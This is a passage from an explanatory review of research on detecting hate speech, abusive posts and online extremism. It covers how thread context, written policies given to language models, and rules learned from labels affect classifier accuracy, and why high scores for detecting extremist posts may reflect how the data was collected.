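*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) uses 6,846 Reddit comments that contained a word from a list of hate terms or replied to a comment that did. Annotators labelled each one as hate, counter-speech or neutral, both with and without seeing the previous comment. The table groups the comments by the label they got when annotators saw the previous comment, and gives the percentage of each group that got each label when annotators did not.

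| Label with the previous comment | Hate without it | Counter-speech without it | Neutral without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4 | 8.4 | 34.2 |
| Counter-speech | 18.7 | 26.2 | 55.1 |
| Neutral | 9.7 | 8.1 | 82.2 |

Annotators who saw only the reply recognised about a quarter of the counter-speech and labelled almost a fifth of it as hate. Weighted by category size, about 38% of all labels changed. Yu and colleagues report that neural networks did significantly better when they also received the previous comment.

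### The name of the community

Where someone posts can also help a classifier. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, used 39,811 Reddit comments that contained a slur, of which 51% were derogatory. They fine-tuned BERT first on the comments alone, then on the comments with the name of their subreddit (the Reddit forum where they appeared). Adding the name raised accuracy only from 88.6% to 89.3%, but the share of reclaimed uses that BERT misclassified as derogatory fell from 47.2% to 39.6%. With the name added, BERT still detected 88% of the derogatory comments.

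Only 553 of the comments were reclaimed, so the improvement is about 42 comments, and the program still got two in five wrong. But it missed no more derogatory comments than before. The subreddit name seems to hint at who the speaker is, because a slur in a forum for gay men is more likely to come from a gay man than the same slur in a forum known for mocking people.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from how researchers chose their posts. Suppose a classifier is right half the time on posts that depend on the thread, and showing it the thread raises this to 80%. Overall accuracy then rises by 1.5 points if 5% of the test posts depend on the thread, as in the Wikipedia comments, and by 11 points if 38% do, as in the Reddit replies. Random variation can hide the smaller gain. Random comments better represent a whole platform, while posts with slurs or hate terms better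 represent the cases that a hate-speech classifier finds difficult.

The kind of context also matters, because a previous comment or a forum's name usually helps clarify what a post means, while a biography often doesn't. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, and others in which generic context had no effect or made results worse. In one of the studies with gains, news titles and earlier comments raised F1 by 2 points when the program only had to separate hate from other posts, and by 6 points when it had to choose among several categories.

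The training labels may also hide the benefit of giving a classifier context. Perspective learned from labels assigned by people who had not seen the thread, so it could not learn how a thread changes the label. Xenos and colleagues think this is probably why its errors grew on the most context-dependent comments, even when it received the previous comment.

None of these experiments measured whether context reduces the confusion between abusive and hateful posts. They tested whether classifiers could tell toxic posts from harmless ones, derogatory uses of slurs from other uses, or hate from counter-speech, and Yu and colleagues counted attacks on individuals as hate. Context should help when a thread shows which group "you people" refers to, but it should help little when a post names its target, as the sentence about referees does. Many of the errors in the earlier sections involve posts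 that name their target.

### What context costs

Platforms already hold much of the information that researchers lack. The previous comment and the name of the forum are often public, and using them doesn't require collecting new facts about the writer. The writer's identity, which matters most for reclaimed slurs, is the most intrusive thing to find out.

One MultiPRIDE team trained a model to estimate, from a user's posts and biography, how likely that user was to be LGBTQ+. A platform that did this would be storing guesses about its users' sexual orientation or gender identity, including users who had never disclosed it, and would have to protect those records from leaks and from governments. The team's best Italian score was 0.856, still below the 0.873 of the organisers' simple classifier, which read only the posts.

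Kurrek and colleagues tried a milder version, using the activity of 12.2 million Reddit users to work out which forums resemble each other. Adding the names of similar forums did no better than adding the forum's own name, so the less intrusive method was enough. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict from a comment alone whether context would change its label, and it reached an AUC of 0.80. A platform could also limit the intrusion by using such a model to decide when a moderator needs to read the thread.

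Even complete context may not reveal intent, which other people can only infer. The cousin at the wedding may be joking, or may despise the bride's family. The author's membership of the targeted group doesn't settle the question, because people also use slurs with contempt against members of their own group. Chance and colleagues asked annotators to assume that the author was a member, and the annotators still disagreed about which posts to report.

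Wang, Koneru and colleagues propose that platforms ask users about their purpose before they post. The answers would provide some evidence of intent without anyone's history being searched, and the question might make some people reconsider posting. It would work less well on people who lie, since the stranger at the wedding could also claim to be joking.

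## Whether large language models given a written definition do better

A large language model can classify posts without labelled examples, so researchers can put a written definition in its prompt and see which errors go away. The three explanations predict different results. If classifiers confuse abusive with hateful posts because they respond to wording, a model that follows the meaning of a sentence should separate them well once it has the definition. If annotators applied the labels inconsistently, a definition should improve the score only a little, and examples of the annotators' own decisions should improve it more. If the classification depends on facts that aren't in the post, neither the definition nor the examples should help much.

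### The case for a written policy

A model that can work out whom a post attacks doesn't need keywords, so it should catch hate in civil language and ignore harmless swearing. Each platform could set its own rules and change them by editing a document instead of labelling thousands of new posts. The model could also name the rule it applied, so users would know what to contest in an appeal. GPT-4o's success at detecting hateful Yoruba tweets from only twenty examples suggests that this approach could work.

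Policies have also grown too long for people to apply easily. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky (a social network similar to Twitter), 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. They then tested whether models could apply Bluesky's policy to 4,000 Bluesky posts that two of the researchers had labelled using the same definitions. They gave each model four versions of the prompt. The shortest had only a one-sentence description of each label, and the others added the platform's reasons for its rules, detailed notes on what each label covers and excludes, or both.

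The detailed notes roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation service. Gemma 4, an open model, reached 0.52, and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41. These results are the best evidence that models use a policy's text. But only 27 of the random posts broke the rules, so Gemini's score comes from about 18 correct flags and 15 wrong ones.

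The score also counts a post as correct if the model flags it under any label, and many of the labels concern nudity or violent images. Bluesky's labels "rude" and "intolerant" correspond roughly to abusive and hateful. Bluesky leaves both to human moderators, while software assigns the image labels. Most disagreements between the two annotators involved these two labels or threats. They initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they finally judged to break the rules.

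The models disagreed in similar places. Gemma 4 often called a post rude when Qwen3.5, another open model, called it harmless. One crude post insulted Christ and then the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerant because it was aimed at Christian belief, and Qwen3.5 labelled it rude because of the language. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute, but they agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.27). For these labels, a long policy still left readers to settle much of the boundary themselves, as the second explanation would predict.

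### One post, two kinds of prompt

A simple policy prompt might be: "Label the post hateful if it attacks people because of a protected characteristic, such as nationality. Label it abusive if it insults or degrades somebody for any other reason. Otherwise label it harmless." Given the post "That Ruritanian referee is a blind rat," the model has to interpret the post and apply these definitions in a single answer. The post compares somebody to an animal and names a nationality, as many hateful posts do, so a model that relies on these cues will label it hateful. But the word "blind" suggests that the writer is angry about a decision on the pitch, which makes the post abusive under these definitions.

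The same policy can also be split into questions:

1. Does the post attack anyone? Yes, it calls somebody a blind rat.
2. Whom does it attack? A referee.
3. For what attribute? For his refereeing.

A fixed rule labels the post hateful if the third answer is a protected characteristic, and abusive if the post attacks somebody for another reason. For "That referee is a rat, like all Ruritanians", the third answer would be nationality, so the label would be hateful.

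Splitting the question shows a reviewer which answer decided the label, but that answer can still be disputed. Someone could argue that the writer would have mentioned the referee's nationality only if it was part of the insult.

Splitting the question in two can also make the label less accurate. Suppose the model calls a post hateful only if it answers yes to two questions, whether there is an attack and whether a protected characteristic is the reason for it. If each answer is independently right 90% of the time, the model finds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of hateful posts and wrongly calls 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of other abusive posts hateful, because it sees the attack but gets the reason wrong. A single question answered correctly 90% of the time would find 90% of hateful posts, with 10% false alarms. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if the separate questions are clearly easier than the combined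 one.

### Adding the definition

In an evaluation called HateDecide, Paschalides and colleagues had models label posts as hateful or not, first without a definition and then with one that the researchers had written from each collection's documentation. Most of the models were small "decision models", which choose one answer from a supplied list. The researchers tested six versions of these, including Jev and Laya, as well as CoPE, a model trained by its developers to apply whatever policy it receives.

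Giving a decision model the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of its labels. This significantly improved agreement with the annotators in 8 of 28 comparisons and reduced it in 8. The other 12 were inconclusive. The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, for four of the models.

| Model | Posts written to fool classifiers | YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments | HateXplain | HateCheck |
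|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.5 | −2.7 | +3.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (4 billion parameters) | −7.2 | +4.1 | +10.3 | −0.8 |
| Decider | +3.3 | −1.0 | −4.7 | +5.8 |
| CoPE | −2.3 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −2.1 |

CoPE did slightly worse with the definition on every collection, although it is designed to apply supplied policies. The largest change in labels, 28%, came from a smaller Qwen3.5 model on HateXplain, where the definition corrected 22% of the labels and made 5.5% wrong. That definition includes a warning that offensive language is not automatically hate, which may be the guidance a weak model most needed.

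These results suggest that a definition is not enough, but they don't show why. HateXplain's creators never published their instructions to annotators, so Paschalides and colleagues used the definition from Davidson and colleagues instead. A model that applied this definition perfectly could still disagree with annotators who had worked from something else. The comparison also left out the strongest models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which always received the definition, so its effect on them is unknown. Both ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the claim that a model will do better by reasoning about the target remains untested here.

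With the definition, GPT-6 Sol had the highest score on three of the four collections. On the YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments, Decider, a model with 2 billion parameters, scored 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol (0.80 against 0.68). GPT-6 Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 short texts and took 1.4 seconds per text, Luna cost 12 cents and took 0.8 seconds, and Jev cost 3 cents and took 0.3 seconds. Jev's macro-F1 was less than 2 points below GPT-6 Sol's on HateCheck and 7 points below on HateXplain with three categories (0.53 against 0.60).

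Wang and Song also added a definition to the prompt in their test of identical sentences about different groups. They used HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the models still missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups. The gap narrowed only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. DeepSeek still classed a threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual, but classed the same threat against a member of any of the other six groups as hate speech.

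The definition made Hy4's labels for immigrants worse. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess of missed hate against immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 mislabelled 13 sentences it had previously labelled correctly, explaining that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups". A model that was only matching words would not have done this. Hy4 took the omission of immigrants from the list literally, but it didn't fully apply the list to groups that were on it. The definition seems to only partly override Hy4's prior idea of what hate speech is.

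All four models had also labelled the same 24 sentences of ordinary abuse as hateful, the error a definition should correct. Wang and Song added the definition only for sentences that name one of the seven groups, so they didn't test whether it corrects this error.

### What splitting the question did

In HateDecide, splitting the definition into questions significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, which the researchers counted separately, splitting the definition lowered the score in 3 of 10 comparisons and raised it in none. Neither GPT-6 Sol nor Luna gained significantly on any collection.

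In one of the gains, the method worked as intended. When asked directly, the smallest Qwen3.5 model labelled almost all the YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments hateful. Asking separate questions removed 1,255 false alarms. In 96% of these, the model classed the comment as abusive but answered that the abuse was not aimed at an innate characteristic. Macro-F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.58, which is still poor, since calling every comment harmless would score 0.43.

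The losses came mostly from the multiplication of errors described above. The definition used for the posts written to fool classifiers requires hate to be intentional. Laya often classified the hate in hateful posts as unintentional, and its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.28. On HateCheck, Decider's recall fell from 0.76 to 0.17.

GPT-6 Sol erred the other way. Its macro-F1 on HateXplain fell from 0.78 to 0.72 because it labelled more posts hateful. When asked about each separately, it apparently found both a targeted group and a demeaning remark in many posts that the annotators had not called hateful. Either the model counts too much as a group attack, or the annotators labelled group attacks as merely offensive. Paschalides and colleagues could not tell which because they had no human answers to the separate questions.

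They also compared splitting with the simpler remedy of asking one question and using 200 labelled posts to choose a better threshold. In nine comparisons, splitting did significantly better only once and significantly worse three times. This gives some support to the second explanation, because a small sample of the annotators' decisions usually helped at least as much as a more careful statement of the rule. But a better threshold also corrects a model that flags too many or too few posts for any other reason.

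Splitting a policy into separate questions can raise or reduce false alarms, depending on how the rule combines the answers. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small safety classifier that accepts any written policy as a yes-or-no question, and reports an F1 of 91.3% on a test with fine-grained categories. Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, asked one question for each of ten labels, and flagged a post if any answer was yes. It flagged 34% of the random posts, of which fewer than 3% broke the rules. If each question independently gave a false yes for 4% of posts, about 34% of posts (1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup>) would get at least one false yes. A general-purpose Mistral model that received the policy in one prompt flagged under 10%.

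Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 on the random posts of 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model that Meta adapted to make Llama Guard 4, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy, so training on one organisation's categories seems hard to undo with a prompt.

### Whether the verdict follows the criterion

A model can agree with most labels under a policy without applying that policy. Suppose one post is unsafe under both criteria A and B, a second is unsafe only under A, and a third is unsafe only under B. A model that calls every post unsafe is right on two of the three posts under each criterion, but right under both criteria for only one post.

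*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open models on the same texts under three criteria: offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. For example, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 called it unsafe under both the intent and the instructions criteria.

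No existing collection had labels for each criterion, so the researchers made their own. GPT-4.1 scored every text from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. A text was labelled unsafe for wording if it scored above 2 for sensitive words. It was labelled unsafe for intent if it scored above 3 for both a harmful theme and approval of the harm, and its approval score was more than 2 points higher than its neutrality score.

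The models did worst on texts where the intent and instructions criteria required different verdicts. Across four collections, they got both verdicts right for 6% to 53% of these texts, compared with an average of 25% for random guessing. They did better when the wording and intent criteria required different verdicts, getting both right for 19% to 78% of texts. Under the wording criterion, they often flagged mild, joking or quoted words, which that criterion excludes.

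Label errors explain only some of this. In a sample of 200 texts, the majority vote of five human annotators matched the calculated labels for 84% of texts on intent and 98% on instructions. A model that always matched the majority vote would therefore get both verdicts right for about 82% of texts, if the errors are independent.

The result supports a version of the first explanation. These models seem to form an overall impression that a text is harmful, partly from its wording, and the criterion in the prompt changes that impression too little. The same tendency would make them confuse abusive posts with hateful ones, since both are plainly nasty. Zhang and colleagues did not test that pair, though, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the ones they used.

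### Rules learned from labelled posts

If the written definition leaves out what annotators actually did, a model could learn the missing part from their labels. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, built a system called LEDGER that does this without retraining the model. It works in four steps:

1. A cheap model labels a few hundred posts using only the policy, and the system records which labels are right and wrong.
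2. A stronger model studies the errors and writes about ten extra rules, each with a note on when it doesn't apply. Exceptions come before the rules that define violations.
3. The cheap model labels the posts again and cites the rule behind each decision, so the system can count the errors that each rule corrected and the correct labels that it spoiled.
4. The system keeps the reliable rules, has the stronger model rewrite the doubtful ones, and deletes those that are useless or harmful.

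On HateXplain, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the cheap model, the extra rules raised macro-F1 over three categories from 0.59 to 0.68. The test set included 137 posts that mentioned one of eight groups but were not hateful. The model labelled 56 of them (41%) hateful with the policy alone and 23 (17%) with the rules added. The table compares this result with others on the same collection. Paschalides and colleagues tested on 1,000 posts and Badhe and Tiwari on 500, so small differences between results mean little.

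| Classifier | What it had to go on | Macro-F1, three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Thousands of labelled posts | 0.64 |
| BERT | The full labelled collection | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Definition | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Definition | 0.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | Definition | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Definition and rules from 480 posts | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.2 | Definition and the same rules | 0.68 |

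Models that had only a definition did worse than a program that counts words. The learned rules brought them level with a BERT trained on the whole collection, and this was true even of GLM-5.2, which had played no part in writing the rules. So the models mainly lacked information about how these annotators used the labels, rather than the ability to understand the posts. About ten sentences could supply much of that information. I think this is the clearest evidence among these studies for the second explanation.

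The policy defines as hateful any content that demeans people on the basis of a protected characteristic. One learned rule has the model label stereotypes about demographic groups or migrants, and abrasive grievances against them, as merely offensive unless the post incites violence, uses severe racial slurs or treats the group as less than human. This rule contradicts the policy, yet it improved agreement with the annotators, correcting 16 labels and making 8 correct ones wrong during training. Still, the model was right on only 30 of the 63 posts for which it cited the rule.

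A platform would have to decide whether it wants such a rule. If the annotators were following a sensible unwritten convention, the rule puts it in writing, so people can read and amend it. But the rule makes the model repeat the annotators' mistake if they were ignoring the definition, and the higher score makes that mistake hard to notice.

On a second collection, Social Bias Frames, the same method produced rules that widened the hateful category instead of narrowing it, because the model given only the policy had missed most implied attacks on groups. Macro-F1 over hateful, offensive and normal posts rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The model also wrongly labelled more non-hateful posts about tracked groups as hateful, up from 2 of 27 (7.4%) to 5 of 27 (18.5%), though chance could account for much of that rise.

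The scores of about 0.68 on HateXplain may be close to the highest its noisy labels allow, since its annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts, but nobody has measured that limit directly. Even with the learned rules, abusive posts were still the hardest to classify, with an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.77 for hateful posts and 0.71 for harmless ones.

These tests provide much less evidence about the effect of missing facts. In the Bluesky study, the annotators and the models both read each post alone, and HateCheck's invented sentences have no thread to read. If a post read alone misleads a model and an annotator in the same way, the model's answer counts as correct, so missing context could cause errors that do not lower the scores. The audit of reclaimed slurs supplied one outside fact, the author's membership of the group, with mixed results.

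## Extremist and radicalising posts: what the high scores measure

Classifiers that detect extremist posts have some of the highest published scores in the field, including a few perfect ones. This may be because extremist movements write in a recognisable way. It may also be because researchers took the extremist posts from one source and the ordinary posts from another, and the classifiers learned to tell the sources apart.

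### Evidence that extremist language is distinctive

Members of a violent movement keep returning to its particular enemies, heroes, slogans and grievances, whereas insults can be about anything. An ideology might therefore be easier to recognise than abuse.

Nouh, Nurse and Goldsmith (2019), in *Understanding the Radical Mind*, tested this on supporters of ISIS. They started from *Dabiq*, the English-language magazine in which ISIS published its propaganda, and derived three kinds of measurement from it and from Twitter:

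- Text: the meaning of a tweet's words, using vectors learned from the magazine, plus the share of violent words and swear words and the use of capitals.
- Behaviour: how often the user tweets, whom the user mentions, and how central the user is among the accounts that mention one another.
- Psychology: a profile of each user, based on counts of words for emotions, motives and pronouns, and its distance from the magazine's average profile.

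They then trained a classifier to separate about 17,000 tweets by more than 100 pro-ISIS accounts from ordinary tweets. In one test the ordinary tweets were on trending topics such as sport and music, and in the other they were by people discussing ISIS without supporting it.

| Measurements used | F1 against tweets on trending topics | F1 against other tweets about ISIS |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.84 | 0.80 |
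| Behaviour | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Psychology | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The text score fell by only four points when both groups were writing about ISIS, so the subject alone cannot explain it.

In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), Lane, Holmes and colleagues at QinetiQ, a British defence company, obtained high scores on a different kind of material. The text carries a copyright date of 2020–2021, so the methods are older than the publication date suggests. The team took 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote, a public collection of quotations. The speakers were terrorists, extremists, British and European politicians, and Islamic campaigners against violence. Three raters who could not see the speakers' names labelled 681 quotations centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist. The classifier detected 97% of the terrorist quotations and 81% of the extremist ones.

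In *Very Fine People*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, Hemphill also found regularities in white supremacist writing. She compared about 275,000 posts from Stormfront and 756,000 from "alt-right" Twitter accounts with 510,000 ordinary Reddit comments. The white supremacists more often named ethnic groups in the plural ("Jews", "whites") and put "white" before words it doesn't usually modify, such as "power". They wrote much the same way on Twitter as on Stormfront, and their main complaints hardly changed between 2015 and 2021.

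### Learning the account instead of the ideology

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 posts from known Grey Banner accounts in 2015 and 1,000 posts from random users in 2018, and labels each post by where it came from.

| Post | Writer | Label in the collection | Is the post extremist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Grey Banner can govern this country | Member, 2015 | Extremist | Yes |
| My train is late again | Member, 2015 | Extremist | No |
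| What a goal! | Football fan, 2018 | Ordinary | No |
| Somebody should abolish elections by force | Football fan, 2018 | Ordinary | Yes |

Two of the four labels are wrong, but a classifier can still match nearly all of them. Grey Banner members mention one another's usernames, the news stories of 2015 differ from those of 2018, and football hardly comes up in one of the two groups. A classifier can predict the label from any of these clues, but one that relies on them would do badly on a real platform, where journalists write about the Grey Banner and its members complain about trains.

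The pro-ISIS tweets have labels of this kind. Whoever compiled them judged accounts by their keywords, contacts and images, and every tweet from a listed account counts as radical. Lane and colleagues had raters judge each quotation separately, and their results suggest how wrong such labels can be. The raters judged 58% of the statements by speakers classed as extremists to be centrist. They judged 22% of the statements by speakers classed as terrorists to be centrist and only 25% to be terrorist.

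The perfect scores in the table are the least informative. Nouh and colleagues calculated one psychological profile per user, so all of a user's tweets have the same profile values. They held back a fifth of the data for testing but don't mention keeping each user's tweets together in either the training set or the test set. If they split the tweets at random, the training set included tweets from nearly every pro-ISIS account, and the classifier only had to match the test tweets to those accounts.

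The profiles would differ even if the two groups wrote in exactly the same way, because the pro-ISIS accounts posted far more tweets. They posted roughly 150 each, compared with about 1.3 for the users discussing ISIS and about 8 for the users in the trending sample. In a single 15-word tweet, the share of sad words is either zero or at least about 7%. Over 150 tweets it might settle at 0.5%. A classifier could therefore pick out the pro-ISIS accounts by their lack of extreme values, which would only show that their owners tweet a lot. The most useful feature in the experiment was the distance from the magazine's average profile, and a profile based on many tweets will usually lie closer to any average.

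The Wikiquote figures have similar weaknesses. From the shares that Lane and colleagues report, 39 of the 48 speakers were centrists, 4 were extremists and 5 were terrorists. Centrists almost never made extremist statements, so nearly all the extremist and terrorist quotations came from nine people. The researchers rotated quotations through the test set without keeping each speaker's quotations together, so the classifier could learn how those nine people talk. The classes also differed partly in topic. In a simple word count, the centrist quotations stood out for British politics, the extremist ones for swearing, religion and American politics, and the terrorist ones for the twin towers and other targets of attacks. The researchers did include the Islamic campaigners so that the classifier would not treat any mention of Islam as a sign of extremism.

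The two headline figures also come from separate tests with two categories each. The 97% comes from separating terrorist quotations from all others. In that test the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the others, which is about 41 false alarms for 27 correct detections, a precision of 0.40. The 81% comes from separating extremist quotations from centrist ones, with the terrorist quotations removed. When one classifier had to choose among all three categories, it labelled 47% of the extremist quotations correctly and 43% as terrorist. That 43% is about 56 quotations, twice the number of real terrorist ones. The confusion between neighbouring categories that affects abusive and hateful posts therefore occurs here too when the test includes all three categories.

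In some extremism datasets, the labels depend on the words in the posts. *Multi-Ideology, Multiclass Online Extremism Dataset, and Its Evaluation Using Machine Learning* (Gaikwad, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2023) sorts extremist posts into propaganda, radicalisation and recruitment. Its dataset combines the pro-ISIS tweets with hateful posts from Stormfront and Gab and newer tweets found by keyword, about 28,000 texts in total. Rather than have people label the texts, the researchers used a program to group those of each ideology into three topics according to which words tend to occur together. They then compared each topic with 200 example posts from earlier studies and gave the whole topic the label of the examples it most resembled, although they acknowledge that the resemblance was weak.

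The best classifier, which counted single words, reached an F1 of 0.68. That score mostly measures how well one way of counting words reproduces another. The collection has no ordinary posts either, so we cannot tell from the score whether the classifier would wrongly flag them. Gaikwad and colleagues also describe a Kazakh collection whose creators labelled posts extremist if they contained certain keywords. A classifier reached an accuracy of 0.99 on it, as expected if its task was to learn the keyword list.

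A fairer test takes extremist and non-extremist posts from the same place and has people read each one. *FASCIST-O-METER* (Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 random posts from Stormfront and Iron March, a neo-fascist forum that closed in 2017. Three paid workers judged each post using guidelines written with political scientists. They labelled 611 posts neo-fascist and 389 not, since forum members also talk about everyday things.

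The best result came from a small version of GPT-4o given some examples in its prompt, with an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.87. Calling every post neo-fascist would give an F1 of about 0.75. The scores imply that the model found 91% of the neo-fascist posts but also flagged about 28% of the others. Gemma 2, an open model, flagged over half of the others when given no examples. These figures are rough, because the test set had only 100 posts and the researchers found some wrong labels in it. They still show that software can do better than guessing when the forum doesn't reveal the label, though with far more mistakes than the perfect scores suggest. Topic can still help in this test, because a post about cooking is easy to rule out on any forum.

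### COUNTER: a harder test

The most thorough public test of these classifiers uses COUNTER, a collection of posts that Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024, *Beyond Dataset Creation*) built with a contractor specialising in extremist material. The contractor searched Twitter, Facebook, Telegram, Reddit, 4chan and other forums for keywords tied to political events. This produced 2,650 posts in English, 2,650 in French and 2,499 in Arabic, written between 2015 and 2023. Most of the English and French posts come from the far right, and most of the Arabic ones from jihadists.

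Each post has two main labels. The radicalisation level has six values:

1. no radical content
2. expressing radical views
3. using radical propaganda
4. association with a radical group
5. dehumanising outsiders
6. calling for violence against others

The other label, call for action, rates how strongly a post urges people to do something, in five steps from "negative" to "very high".

The radicalisation scale ranks different kinds of things in a single order. One post can share a group's slogan, indicate that its author belongs to the group and dehumanise the group's enemies. The scale's fifth level is also close to the definition of a hateful post.

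The contractor labelled everything according to fixed guidelines. Riabi and colleagues knew little about how the labelling had gone, so they had two trained linguists relabel the French posts and 921 of the English ones. They gave the linguists little detail to encourage them to use their own judgement. The table shows the agreement among the three sets of labels, measured by kappa, and the macro-F1 of a classifier that predicts the call for action. The classifier is XLM-T, a multilingual transformer that its developers had trained further on 200 million tweets.

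| Language | Kappa, radicalisation level | Kappa, call for action | Classifier's macro-F1, call for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.26 | 0.13 | 64.6 |
| French | 0.50 | 0.43 | 65.7 |
| Arabic | Not measured | Not measured | 59.4 |

A kappa of 0.13 means agreement barely better than chance. Both linguists were native French speakers, which may explain part of the gap between the languages. They also found the English posts cruder and more violent than the French ones. Judging by the guidelines experiment of Röttger and colleagues, the low figures also reflect how little guidance the linguists had.

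The classifier's scores are well above the 20 or so that random guessing would give with five categories, but they depend on whose labels count as correct. For French, Riabi and colleagues trained the classifier on three versions of the labels and tested each resulting classifier against all three. The versions were the contractor's labels, the majority vote of the contractor and the two linguists, and labels produced by MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones.

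| Trained on | Tested on contractor's labels | Tested on MACE labels | Tested on majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's labels | 65.7 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
| MACE labels | 53.2 | 57.9 | 57.6 |
| Majority labels | 53.5 | 55.6 | 56.7 |

In the top row, the same classifier scores 15 points lower on the same test posts when the answer key changes, even though the alternative keys include the contractor's own votes. So part of the original 65.7 came from learning how the contractor used the scale, and a platform that bought such a classifier would get the contractor's idea of what "high" means. The answer keys may also differ in how many posts they place at each level, which affects macro-F1, but that would hardly change the conclusion.

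Many of the errors are matters of degree. When the model was trained to predict a number on the scale instead of a category, its errors were nearly always of one level. Its macro-F1 was lower than the ordinary classifier's, at 49 to 56, but it ranked posts slightly better. Its rank correlation with the contractor's labels was 0.78 in English, 0.73 in French and 0.63 in Arabic. Its scores could reasonably set the order in which human reviewers read posts, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a post is above or below a fixed line. Both models had most trouble with the highest levels, where a mistake matters most.

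### Shared, coded and polite vocabulary

Many people use a movement's words without supporting it. "Grey Banner gunman kills three" is news, and "First they buy you dinner, then they tell you that voting has failed" could be a warning from a former member. *Contextual Semantics for Radicalisation Detection on Twitter* describes detection by word lists as highly inaccurate for news, harmless religious posts and posts that argue against extremism. The study compared about 17,000 tweets by pro-ISIS users with 97,000 by general users, all containing terms associated with radicalisation. The words around those terms differed between the two groups, and classifiers that used those surrounding words did better than classifiers that ignored them.

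This makes the task harder and the test better, because the vocabulary no longer identifies the group. But the two groups are still different sets of accounts, so the surrounding words could reflect the writers' interests as well as their opinions. A more convincing test would use news reports, sermons and counter-extremist posts that people had labelled one by one.

The opposite problem is that extremist posts can look harmless to an outsider. Hemphill found that white supremacists swear less than is usual on social media, which makes them seem respectable and helps them get past filters that look for offensive language. A classifier trained on abusive posts has mostly learned to look for the kind of language they use less of. Hemphill therefore recommends that platforms give less weight to swearing and train their software on posts from extremist sites. Classifiers would need to use the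 features she identified carefully, because historians, journalists and the targets of racism also write about "Jews" and "whites" in the plural. The ordinary comments she used for comparison all came from Reddit, so the difference in swearing may partly be a difference between websites.

Some groups also invent words. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and from Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. On the Incels forum, "going ER" means committing a mass murder, after a killer with those initials. Llama 3.3, an open language model released in 2024, defined it as extreme emotional distress. A moderator relying on that definition would read a post praising a mass murder as a sign that its writer was in distress.

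The researchers asked specialists in each movement to decide which of 3,050 candidate words per forum belonged to that forum's private language, then gave seven language models the same task. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. Its Incels score depended heavily on words containing a few parts, such as "-cel", that members attach to almost anything. Without those words, the score was 71.0.

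Explaining the words was harder, but context helped a lot. Given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, the model explained 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With full instructions and ten posts in which the word appeared, it explained 90.3%. For Stormfront the best figure was about 74%, probably because that forum uses more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader cannot guess from the sentence. Newer models may already know more of these terms. But the forums keep producing new ones, and a model has context for them only if somebody supplies recent posts.

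Further training on extremist forums also helps. When de Kock and colleagues trained XLM-T on millions of posts from the two forums before training it on COUNTER, its English score for call for action rose from 64.6 to 66.7, and to 69.0 when it was also trained to recognise the names of people and places. Its score for radicalisation level rose from 56.4 to 60.0. Posts from Incels alone also helped, although COUNTER consists mainly of far-right and jihadist material, so the movements may have some similarities in how they write. These gains are small compared with the 15 points lost when the annotators changed.

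A post that uses a forum's private language isn't necessarily extremist. Members use the same words to discuss exercise and films, and researchers and former members know them too.

### Whether a post radicalises anybody

All of these classifiers score a post's content. Whether the post draws anybody towards a movement is a separate question, as with the invitation to eat on Thursday. Measuring that would require knowing who read the post, what they believed before, and what they did afterwards.

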